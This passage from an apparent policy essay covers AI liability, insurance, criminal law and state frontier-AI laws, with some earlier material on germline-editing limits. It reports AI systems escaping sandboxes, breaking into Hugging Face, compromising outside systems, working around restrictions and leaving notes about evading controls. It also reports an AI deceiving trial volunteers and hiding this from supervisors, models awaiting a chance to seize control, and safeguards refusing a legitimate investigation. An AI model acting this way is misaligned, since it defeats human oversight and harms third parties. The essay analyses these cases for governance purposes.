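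Tie has pointed to state right-to-try laws as a way around the federal ban on heritable editing, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026). Montana's law looks unpromising for that purpose because an edited embryo would first have to complete an early trial, and the ban stops the FDA from allowing one. The law is much more useful for drugs and gene therapies that adults take in the hope of living longer.

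Countries can sometimes prosecute their citizens for what they do abroad. In 2024 Italy made it a crime for Italians to use surrogate mothers abroad, punishable by up to two years in prison. A similar law could cover embryo editing, but prosecutors would need evidence from an unwilling foreign clinic, and judges might hesitate to jail the parents of a small child. The law would probably deter doctors and companies more than parents, because doctors and companies need to advertise.

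### Why some limits hold better

Greely's argument explains some of these practices much better than others. Because jurisdictions set their own laws, people can travel to one that allows what theirs prohibits, but they also need a provider who can do the work and a benefit that justifies the trip.

| Practice | Who has to cooperate | What they risk | Can outsiders detect it? | How well limits hold |
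|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning and embryo editing | Skilled embryologists and a fertility clinic | Medical licence, often prison | Mostly through leaks or advertising | Well so far, with little demand and immature methods |
| Embryo scores | A clinic, plus a company that may be abroad | The clinic's licence; little for the company | Rarely | Badly across borders |
| Doping | A supplier, sometimes a doctor or coach | The athlete's career | Only for a short time after use | Partly |
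| Adult treatments abroad | One willing clinic | Little where the treatment is legal | Often, because clinics advertise | Badly |

Medical licensing is a powerful control because a doctor can lose their career for one illegal procedure. Regulators also know who the doctors are, whereas anyone can sell pills online. The threat works best when nearly every country treats the procedure as misconduct, because a doctor who loses a licence in one country then cannot easily move to another. Nearly every country still treats embryo editing this way, but that is no longer true of experimental treatments for adults.

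To detect most reproductive enhancements, the authorities will depend on staff who disclose them and companies that advertise them, because examining the child often reveals little. Cloning would be easier to detect, since a clone would share nearly all of one person's DNA and a simple family test could expose it. An edited child looks like any other, and an investigator might need DNA from both parents to find the change. Selecting an embryo for a higher intelligence score leaves no trace in the child's DNA, because the parents could have had the same child by chance.

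The shortage of skilled providers may not last. An embryologist would edit an embryo by injecting material into an egg during IVF, which the co-founder of Preventive has estimated could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. IVF already accounts for about 96,000 births a year in the United States, so many laboratories have most of the equipment. If a reliable method were published, the number of clinics able to use it could grow from a handful to hundreds. Enforcing the limits would then depend much more on whether governments were still willing to revoke the licences of clinics that used it.

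## Would liability make AI developers prevent catastrophe?

Bans and licences work only if officials know which activities to forbid. Liability leaves that judgement to developers, who know their systems better, and makes them pay for any harm. The American law professor Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that this directly addresses the main problem, which is that AI companies have too little reason to be careful. A company that builds a powerful AI system keeps the profits, but much of the risk falls on people who never bought or used it.

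In theory, a developer that has to pay for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, without an official having to work out which precautions are worthwhile. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of causing $100 million of damage, and better monitoring would cut that to 5 per cent. The monitoring would save the developer an expected $5 million, so the developer would pay $2 million for it but not $8 million. Society would also lose by spending $8 million to prevent an expected $5 million of damage.

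A tax on risk would have the same effect as liability if officials could measure the risk in advance. Weil supports taxing carbon dioxide because a ton of it does the same damage whoever emits it. But two AI systems of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. If one of them injures someone, a court can often trace the injury to that system afterwards.

### One injury under three legal rules

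Weil often uses the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its supervisors. Some volunteers become seriously ill and sue the developer. The legal rule determines what they have to prove.

Under negligence, injured people must identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented their injuries. They might succeed if other leading developers tested their systems for deception and the defendant did not. If nobody knew how to prevent the deception, they would probably lose. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says that a court would not normally ask whether the developer should have built the system at all. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver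 was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was necessary.

Product liability in the United States often works much like negligence, although lawyers usually call it strict. It is strict for manufacturing defects, such as a copy of the model shipped with the wrong parameters. The volunteers' complaint is about the design, so they would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. They could also complain about missing warnings. But product liability covers only products from commercial sellers, so it would not help them if a drug company had built the system for its own trials.

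True strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Under this rule, the volunteers would only have to show that their injuries came from the danger that makes the activity abnormal, and the developer could not avoid liability by proving it had been careful. Weil thinks judges could extend the rule to AI systems with unpredictable abilities and uncontrollable goals, but he does not expect them to do so soon.

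Strict liability gives developers a stronger reason to do safety research than negligence does. Under negligence, a developer that follows established practice owes nothing, so it gains little by inventing a safer method. Under strict liability, it pays for every injury it causes, so it benefits from any method that prevents one. This incentive matters a great deal for advanced AI because the established safety methods are not good enough.

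In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) warns that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if the extra safety is worth less than the increase in what they pay to insure against injury. This is a good objection for ordinary injuries, which health insurance often covers already, but a weaker one for a catastrophe that mainly hurts people who never used the system and could not have insured against it.

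### Ordinary harms under current law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if one is likely and the technology is too complicated for the claimant to prove it. The volunteers in Weil's example would therefore have a better chance of winning in Europe than in most American courts.

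The directive is less useful against catastrophe. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. A bank or power company that lost billions in an AI cyberattack would have to rely on other law. Unless the member state has removed the defence, a developer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which developers of the most advanced systems are the most likely to be able to show.

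In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove negligence in cases about AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so those cases still depend on national law. England has no statute specifically on AI liability either. According to Pinsent Masons, a group of legal experts called the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that existing English law covers many harms from AI. Employers may be liable for how their staff use it, professionals for using it without reasonable skill and care, and producers under product liability rules.

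The clearest test so far comes from American lawsuits over chatbots. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claim proceed, treating the app as a product to the extent that the claim concerned its design. That August, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) reports that seven more families filed suits in November, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide.

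The companies changed their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in November Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The lawsuits probably contributed to the product changes, but so did pressure from the Federal Trade Commission, Congress and California.

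These cases suit liability well because the victims were identifiable and had families, and the companies could afford the damages and fix part of the problem by changing who used the product. A catastrophe might have none of these features.

### Harm larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof if it could cause more harm than it can pay for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this weakens the company's incentives to prevent harm. Suppose a company spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. Society is best off when *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* is as low as possible. But if the company's assets *y* are smaller than *h*, it will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. It will then spend too little on care, and may take up an activity that it should have avoided.

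If a precaution costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, it saves society an expected $5 billion, so the developer should take it. But a developer with $50 billion in assets would lose only those assets in the catastrophe, so the precaution saves it an expected $250 million (0.5 per cent of $50 billion). That is less than the precaution costs, so the developer will not take it. The precaution would be worth the money only to a company with at least $200 billion to lose.

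Shavell also found that negligence can work better than strict liability here. If a court counted the precaution as reasonable care, a developer that took it would owe nothing after an accident. Taking the precaution would therefore remove the developer's whole 1 per cent chance of losing everything, rather than half of it as under strict liability, so it would be worthwhile for any company with more than $100 billion. This advantage depends on the court knowing which precautions are reasonable, and courts often would not know this for advanced AI.

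The problem gets worse as the possible harm grows. Weil points out in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to prevent even greater harm.

Some AI developers have far more than $50 billion to lose. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which developers could pay a sudden $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover. Based on mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each was worth more than $1 trillion, but many start-ups probably could not. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion and OpenAI's at $300 billion. The leading start-ups have since become much more valuable, which brings them closer to the companies that could clearly pay.

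The $1 billion precaution is well worth its cost to owners with more than $1 trillion to lose. They could have to pay the full $1 trillion in damages, so the precaution saves them the same $5 billion that it saves society. Liability therefore gives developers a much stronger incentive as they grow richer, at least for harms of up to about $1 trillion.

An AI catastrophe could cost more than the company that caused it is worth. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the chance of a loss that size by half a percentage point would save society $80 billion, but it would save a $2 trillion company at most $10 billion, because the company can't lose more than it is worth. Victims might also collect little of that $2 trillion, since market value consists mostly of investors' hopes for future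 profits, which could disappear in the week of the catastrophe. The owners would still suffer that loss, so the deterrent would remain. A company could also limit its liability by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell proposes letting victims sue the parent company in such cases.

Trout doubts that a lack of assets is the main problem anyway. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident, because they are racing for a market they consider enormously important and because founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. This is a serious objection to relying on liability at all. The theory depends on managers weighing expected losses accurately, and a manager who thinks a catastrophe is impossible will expect to pay nothing for it.

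Liability could not be enforced after human extinction, because the claimants, the judge and the defendant would all be dead. Fear of their own deaths would deter the developer's managers somewhat, but they might still accept a risk that is far too high for everyone else. In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines a company with a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion. This exceeds the company's expected gain of $50 billion, so the gamble is bad for the world, even though it is very attractive to the company.

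### Paying for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk, on top of compensation for the victims. Suppose a system's uninsurable risk has an expected cost of $1 billion, and the system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a smaller harm that the developer can pay for. The punitive damages for that smaller harm should then be $10 billion, because a 10 per cent chance of paying $10 billion costs the developer $1 billion on average.

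Weil applies the idea to the clinical trial. He supposes that 100 volunteers each suffered $100,000 of harm, and that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each volunteer would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

These figures are right only if a lawsuit of this kind was certain to arise. If its chance was 10 per cent, the volunteers would have to receive $20 billion between them. Weil's general formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, allows for this. A claimant's punitive damages are

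*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ),

where *N* is the expected cost of the uninsurable risk, *C*ₚ is the claimant's own loss and *C*ₜ is the total payable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause. A 10 per cent chance of $10 million in injuries makes *C*ₜ just $1 million, which gives the $20 billion. But Weil also suggests that juries could estimate *C*ₜ from the harm the system has actually done. That would bring the award back to $2 billion, and the developer would expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk.

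The last part of the formula encourages developers to choose precautions that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. *E*ₚ measures how much precautions against the claimant's injury also reduce that risk. If precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, *E*ₚ is 1. If they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10 per cent, it is 0.2. *E*ₐ is the average of this measure across all the payable harms. A developer would therefore pay most for the injuries whose prevention would most reduce the risk of catastrophe. Without this adjustment, it might save money by preventing small accidents while doing nothing about the catastrophic risk.

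The most obvious difficulty is proving *N*. Experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and a jury would have to pick a number. If one expert put the chance in the clinical trial case at 0.002 per cent and another at 2 per cent, the total award could be anywhere from $20 million to $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI depends on some estimate of the risk, even if officials never state it, and that a jury can at least study how a particular system failed. He adds that juries need not be accurate in each case as long as they are not biased in one direction. This is a fair answer to regulators who claim they can estimate the risk better than a jury, but it is less reassuring to a developer, who would face perhaps one such trial and could not count on errors averaging out.

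American law is a bigger obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which the volunteers could rarely prove. The Constitution also limits how far the award can exceed compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said few awards above a single-digit ratio would be acceptable, and Weil's example has a ratio of 200 to 1. He argues that the limit exists partly to give defendants fair notice, which a clear statute would provide. State legislatures could also drop the recklessness requirement. He does not expect judges to make these changes on their own, since they ignored a similar proposal by Shavell and the economist Mitchell Polinsky in the 1990s.

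Near misses might also be too rare. A system that was planning to take control and understood its situation might behave perfectly until it could succeed, so no smaller case would reach a court. Weil concedes that his proposal would then fail and other policies would be needed. But he points out that the proposal only requires developers to expect such cases, not to lose many of them. He also thinks some dangerous systems would reveal themselves because they pursued only a short-term goal or tried to take control too early. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI models partly supports him. It did limited damage to an identifiable company, through the same containment failures that could lead to far greater harm.

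If near misses are rare, the developer may also be unable to pay. A risk with an expected cost of $10 billion and a 20 per cent chance of a payable case requires an award of $50 billion, which is everything the company in Shavell's problem owns. If near misses are any rarer, the award exceeds the company's assets and the deterrent weakens again. A $2 trillion company could pay even if the chance were only 0.5 per cent. Weil's remedy therefore becomes more practical as the leading companies grow, although it still would not work well against small developers.

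Liability would also do little about foreign companies unless their governments enforced American judgments, and Weil doubts that a treaty requiring this is feasible. Courts also could not trace every harm. If one company publishes a powerful model and its rivals respond by taking fewer precautions, no court will hold the first company liable for what the rivals' systems do.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

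Weil also wants legislators to require insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems. A developer could then deploy a system only if it could find a policy it could afford. Weil thinks this would restrain overconfident founders, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. He also prefers insurers to the private auditors that some legislators want to license. Developers would choose and pay those auditors, who might be lenient to keep their customers, whereas insurers would be risking their own money.

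Compulsory liability insurance can make people more careful, but only if the insurer can observe their care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers a person with $100,000 who might cause $1 million of harm. Reducing the probability of harm by 0.1 of a percentage point saves that person $100 on average. With $500,000 of compulsory cover, the same care should reduce the premium by $500, so the person has five times the reason to be careful. If the insurer cannot observe the care, the premium stays the same, and people whose insurance protects their own assets have less to fear from an accident than they had without it.

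AI insurers could check a developer's security against theft and the results of outside tests. Charging more for systems that are hard to examine, as Weil proposes, would reward openness. But insurers would struggle to tell whether a system that behaves well in tests would also behave well when it had a chance to do serious harm.

The available insurance cover is also too small. Weil says that policies currently reach about $10 billion, and Trout thinks a company could buy at most $20 billion by combining several. If a company with $50 billion added $20 billion of cover, the expected saving from the $1 billion precaution would rise from $250 million to only $350 million. Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks, because an insurer could not pay for those losses either. He argues that many of the same precautions, such as better containment and monitoring, reduce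 both ordinary and extreme risks. That is plausible, but an insurer would still gain nothing from precautions that reduce only the extreme risks.

Insurers are wary of AI even at much smaller sums. Trout reported in late 2025 that they were adding AI exclusions to their policies, and that Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, was introducing exclusions for generative AI. He thought existing policies still covered most harms AI had caused so far, but that catastrophes were different because nearly all policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Some insurers do sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London cover losses from chatbot errors.

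Nuclear power is the usual model for insuring against catastrophe. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must carry insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, the owners of every other reactor have to contribute. The Act also caps the industry's total liability, now at roughly $16 billion. In 2024 Weil rejected the Act as a model for AI because the cap leaves the public to bear any losses above it. He argued that a cap may be acceptable for reactors because regulators know how to make them safe, but that nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe.

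By 2026 he was recommending one part of the Act, the shared payments after an accident. If five AI companies with $50 billion each had to share the bill, victims could claim up to $250 billion. Sharing alone would not persuade any of the companies to take the $1 billion precaution, because each would still have only its own $50 billion to lose. But the other four would want it to take the precaution, so the effect of sharing would depend on whether they could require it.

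AI developers could insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes one for the leading AI companies, modelled on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which has helped the nuclear industry regulate itself. Trout also supports the idea, but expects companies to form a mutual only if the law requires insurance against catastrophe and forbids each company from meeting that requirement through an insurer of its own. A mutual could inspect its members and refuse to cover careless ones, but it might also be lenient with all of them if they chose racing each other over safety.

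Large punitive damages are hard to insure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that some scholars want to limit or abolish them in cases about AI catastrophes, while Weil wants to expand them. An insurer can study how likely a system is to fail, but predicting what a jury will award over a disaster that never happened is much harder. Some states, including California and New York, do not let companies insure against punitive damages. A developer there would have to pay them itself, which is good for deterrence but means that no insurer would be checking those risks.

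Money to cover a catastrophe could also come from outside the insurance industry. Reti and Weil suggest catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn high interest but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. They estimate that five companies paying $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is at most 0.05 per cent of a $1 trillion loss, so the main benefit would be public information about risk. If investors demanded much higher interest from one developer than from another, everyone could see which they considered more dangerous.

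Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes making the government the insurer of last resort. Developers would have to pay it a fee based on experts' estimates of the risk, and a scoring system would reward the experts for honest estimates. This is the only one of these schemes that would charge developers for the risk of extinction before any harm occurs, so it would work even if there were no near misses. But the fee is in effect the tax on risk that Weil considers impractical, because officials would have to set it before anyone had seen the system fail. The choice between the two proposals depends on whether it is safer to rely on experts' forecasts or on a near miss happening before a catastrophe.

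### Bills that would widen or block liability

Weil wants legislators to act early, because courts can settle the rules only after somebody has been hurt. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal, adds that if AI advanced very quickly, the first cases might not finish in time to influence anyone. American legislators disagree about whether to strengthen liability or protect companies from it. The federal bills below come from Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), and Weil describes the state measures.

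| Measure | Effect on liability | Status in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | Lets people and businesses sue developers and deployers in federal law for harm from AI | In the Senate |
| RISE Act (federal) | Gives some developers immunity from civil suits if they meet certain conditions | In the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Sets safety duties for developers of the most advanced AI and overrides some state laws on the same subject | In the House |
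| SB 813 (California) | Would have shielded developers that met a private body's safety standards | Failed |
| AI law (Connecticut) | Lets approved private bodies certify companies, which helps the companies in court but does not fully protect them | Enacted |

The AI LEAD Act, from Democrat Richard Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would also make foreign developers name a representative in the United States to accept lawsuits on their behalf. That would make it easier to sue them, but not to collect damages. The bill would help people like the chatbot families, but as Steptoe describes it, it does nothing specific about harms too large for a company to pay for.

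The RISE Act would reduce deterrence in the cases where liability works best. Weil's criticism of the Californian shield also applies to it. Liability gives a developer a reason to take any precaution that is worth its cost, but a shield narrows this to the precautions needed to earn it. Immunity makes more sense when the legislature knows which precautions are right, and it does not know this for advanced AI.

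The FRONTIER Act could affect liability less directly. According to Steptoe, it would stop states from imposing new transparency duties on developers concerning catastrophic risks. That restriction does not obviously cover ordinary injury lawsuits, but judges sometimes decide that a federal safety scheme has replaced the right to sue under state law. Weil recommends that any such scheme include a savings clause, which states that the scheme preserves that right.

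## What rules on misuse, disclosure and licensing can reach

Besides providing for damages, legislatures can punish people who misuse AI and require developers to disclose risks or seek approval before anything goes wrong. Karchevskyi and colleagues rely heavily on limiting misuse. This helps when a person sets out to do harm, but it offers little when an AI system does something nobody intended.

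### Punishing misuse

A criminal conviction normally requires a guilty act and a guilty mind. For theft, the act is taking someone else's property, and the guilty mind includes knowing that it belongs to someone else. A person who picks up the wrong phone by mistake has done the act but has not committed theft.

The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 applies these ideas to sexual images, including those made with AI. For a fake image of an adult, the guilty act is publishing a realistic picture of an identifiable person without their consent. The publisher must do so knowingly, and must either intend harm or cause it. The maximum prison sentence is two years, or three if the image shows a child. The Act covers fakes made by any technological means, so it should not become outdated as quickly as the Ukrainian clause on computer fraud.

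The threat of prison probably deters people with jobs and reputations to lose, especially if the victim would guess who was responsible. It does much less to deter an anonymous publisher abroad or a teenager who doesn't expect the police to get involved. So the Act also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of notice, as Steptoe explains. Removal helps the victim even if nobody identifies the culprit, although the image may already have spread. Someone who makes a fake but never publishes it does not commit the offence. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would give victims a right to sue, including against some people who make or request such images.

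Punishment is a weak defence against someone who plans to spread a disease, because that person may accept prison or expect to die. American law already allows a life sentence for possessing a germ for use as a weapon, so a harsher penalty would add little. Rules on DNA orders are meant to keep the attacker from getting the material. A customer sends a genetic sequence as a computer file, and a company makes the DNA and ships it. Under the White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), suppliers were to compare orders with known dangerous sequences, check that anyone ordering a match had a legitimate reason, and keep records.

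Screening can stop a person whom prison would not deter, because the supplier can refuse the order. But the framework was a condition of federal research funding, not a criminal law, so a private buyer could still use a supplier that did not screen. A buyer could also split a sequence among several companies so that none saw enough of it to become suspicious. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

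AI developers also try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests, but these refusals can block legitimate work too. When Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyse a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's escaped models, the providers' safeguards blocked its requests. According to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

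### Harm without an offender

The July attack was a serious break-in, but no one was obviously guilty of a crime. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that nobody told the models to leave their test environment or attack another company.

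Anthropic responded to OpenAI's problem by checking more than 141,000 of its own test runs, and found that three of its models had compromised the systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further unintended actions on real websites. In most of these cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

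The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Courts have never found criminal intent in a machine. A company can be guilty, but Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the looming problem of criminal scienter* explains that its guilt depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees. Just Security points out that prosecutors also could not easily treat the employees as accomplices, because aiding a crime requires deliberate participation.

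The same requirement would make it hard to convict a company whose model helped a human criminal. The Florida Attorney General's office announced that prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation after reading ChatGPT's conversations with a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025. To convict OpenAI as his accomplice, prosecutors would normally have to show that someone at the company meant to help him.

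In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think existing law might still apply to escaped agents. They point to a clause of the hacking law that covers a person who "recklessly causes damage", and argue that a company could be reckless if it disabled a capable model's safeguards and left it connected to outside networks. But the clause applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization". The company would have to intend the unauthorized access, even if it caused the damage only recklessly, and there is no sign that OpenAI's staff intended such access.

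Cohen and colleagues also cite the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers in 1988. An appeal court upheld his conviction, even though the program did its damage without further instructions from him. This precedent would help convict a criminal who sent an AI agent after a victim. It is less useful against OpenAI, because Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers.

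British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya notes that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to gain unauthorised access. Another of its offences covers defendants who were reckless about causing damage, but only if they knew that what they did was unauthorised.

### The legal response to the July attack

The authorities have so far relied on civil law. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said the company would not take legal action for now, and asked legislators to update the law.

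In August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, including any notes that an agent had left for "future versions of itself" about escaping the company's controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). In their letter, quoted in City & State PA (2026), they wrote that OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. In October, the Federal Trade Commission sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

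California sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the company's practices a public nuisance and asking a judge to order changes and take away any profits from those practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state also sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither claim requires the state to prove that anyone intended a break-in.

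California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had told the public about only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic's disclosures support that reply, but the reply does not address the allegation that OpenAI misled the public.

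The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be just $400,000. The claim about misleading statements could be worth far more, because California courts sometimes count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson on that basis, for its marketing of pelvic mesh. The order to change OpenAI's practices would probably do more than the money to prevent another escape.

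### Recklessness and corporate offences

Mishcon de Reya asks whether legislators should make it an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm. A person is usually reckless if they know about a serious and unjustified risk and take it anyway. OpenAI could argue that nobody had foreseen this kind of escape, but the next company could not easily argue that. The law professor Ryan Calo told AFP that foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard" to prove in future (eNCA, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*).

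Calo nevertheless thinks a criminal case would probably fail. He describes a reckless developer as one who was "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and went ahead. This definition is stricter than the usual one, and almost no developer would be guilty under it, since hardly anyone would run a test they were nearly certain would end in a crime. A useful new offence would have to define recklessness as knowingly taking an unreasonable risk.

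Legislators could also let courts convict a company without convicting an employee. Under a 2007 British law, a company commits corporate manslaughter if the way it organises its work causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and senior managers played a substantial part in that breach. Since September 2025, a large British company has also been guilty of an offence if an employee or agent commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. A similar law for AI could make a company guilty if its system did something that would be a crime for a human, unless the company had taken reasonable precautions.

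This would solve the problem of intent, but it could discourage companies from looking for incidents. Cohen and colleagues report that two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the intrusion. The public found out because Anthropic searched its own records, and a company that feared prosecution would have a good reason not to search. A legislature could reduce this deterrent by lowering the penalty for companies that promptly report their own incidents and raising it for those that hide them.

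The defence of reasonable precautions could also add paperwork without improving safety much. Cohen and colleagues already advise companies to record the risk assessment, the containment measures and the people responsible before they disable any safeguard, because a documented analysis can be an effective defence. Having to sign such a document would make some engineers think harder, but others would treat it as a form to fill in.

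### Three state laws

Criminal law can deter developers in advance, but they normally don't have to explain their conduct until there has been an offence. Three American states have chosen to require the largest developers to explain their precautions before any offence occurs.

| Law | Main duties | Who has to comply | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, with the heaviest duties for those with revenue above $500 million | January 2026 |
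| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Developers of the most advanced models with revenue above $500 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, and an independent audit every year | Large developers of the most advanced models | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes California's law, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares it with New York's, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the audits.

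The fines are small compared with the companies' revenue. California can impose up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which is $1 million about every eight minutes. Even for a company at the $500 million threshold, a $1 million fine would be only 0.2 per cent of revenue. The British draft ban on superintelligence would allow a fine of 10 per cent of annual turnover, which would be nearly $7 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate.

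California's incident-reporting rule failed in its first major case. According to KQED, it did not require OpenAI to disclose the July attack, because it mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The law also covers some models that deceive their developers to get around controls, except in tests designed to bring out that behaviour. The state might argue that this exception does not apply because OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking, not deception. But a duty to report should not depend on such a fine distinction.

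Earlier drafts of the law were stricter. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a predecessor, SB 1047, because he thought regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, accepted a weaker one the next year. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. Wiener still considers the law strong but told KQED that the work was not finished.

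New York's 72-hour reporting deadline improves on California's 15 days, but a short deadline helps only if the company knows what has happened. California's period starts when the company discovers the problem, so it would have started late for OpenAI, which was slow to notice its escaped agents. A developer with poor monitoring therefore gets more time to report than one that notices a problem immediately. Legislators could correct this by setting minimum standards for monitoring as well as a deadline.

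The thresholds also leave out small companies. This spares start-ups from expensive paperwork, and few of them can now afford to build the most dangerous models. But the California Legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller developers may pose serious catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need further laws. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ after three years, far below the threshold.

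### A licence in all but name

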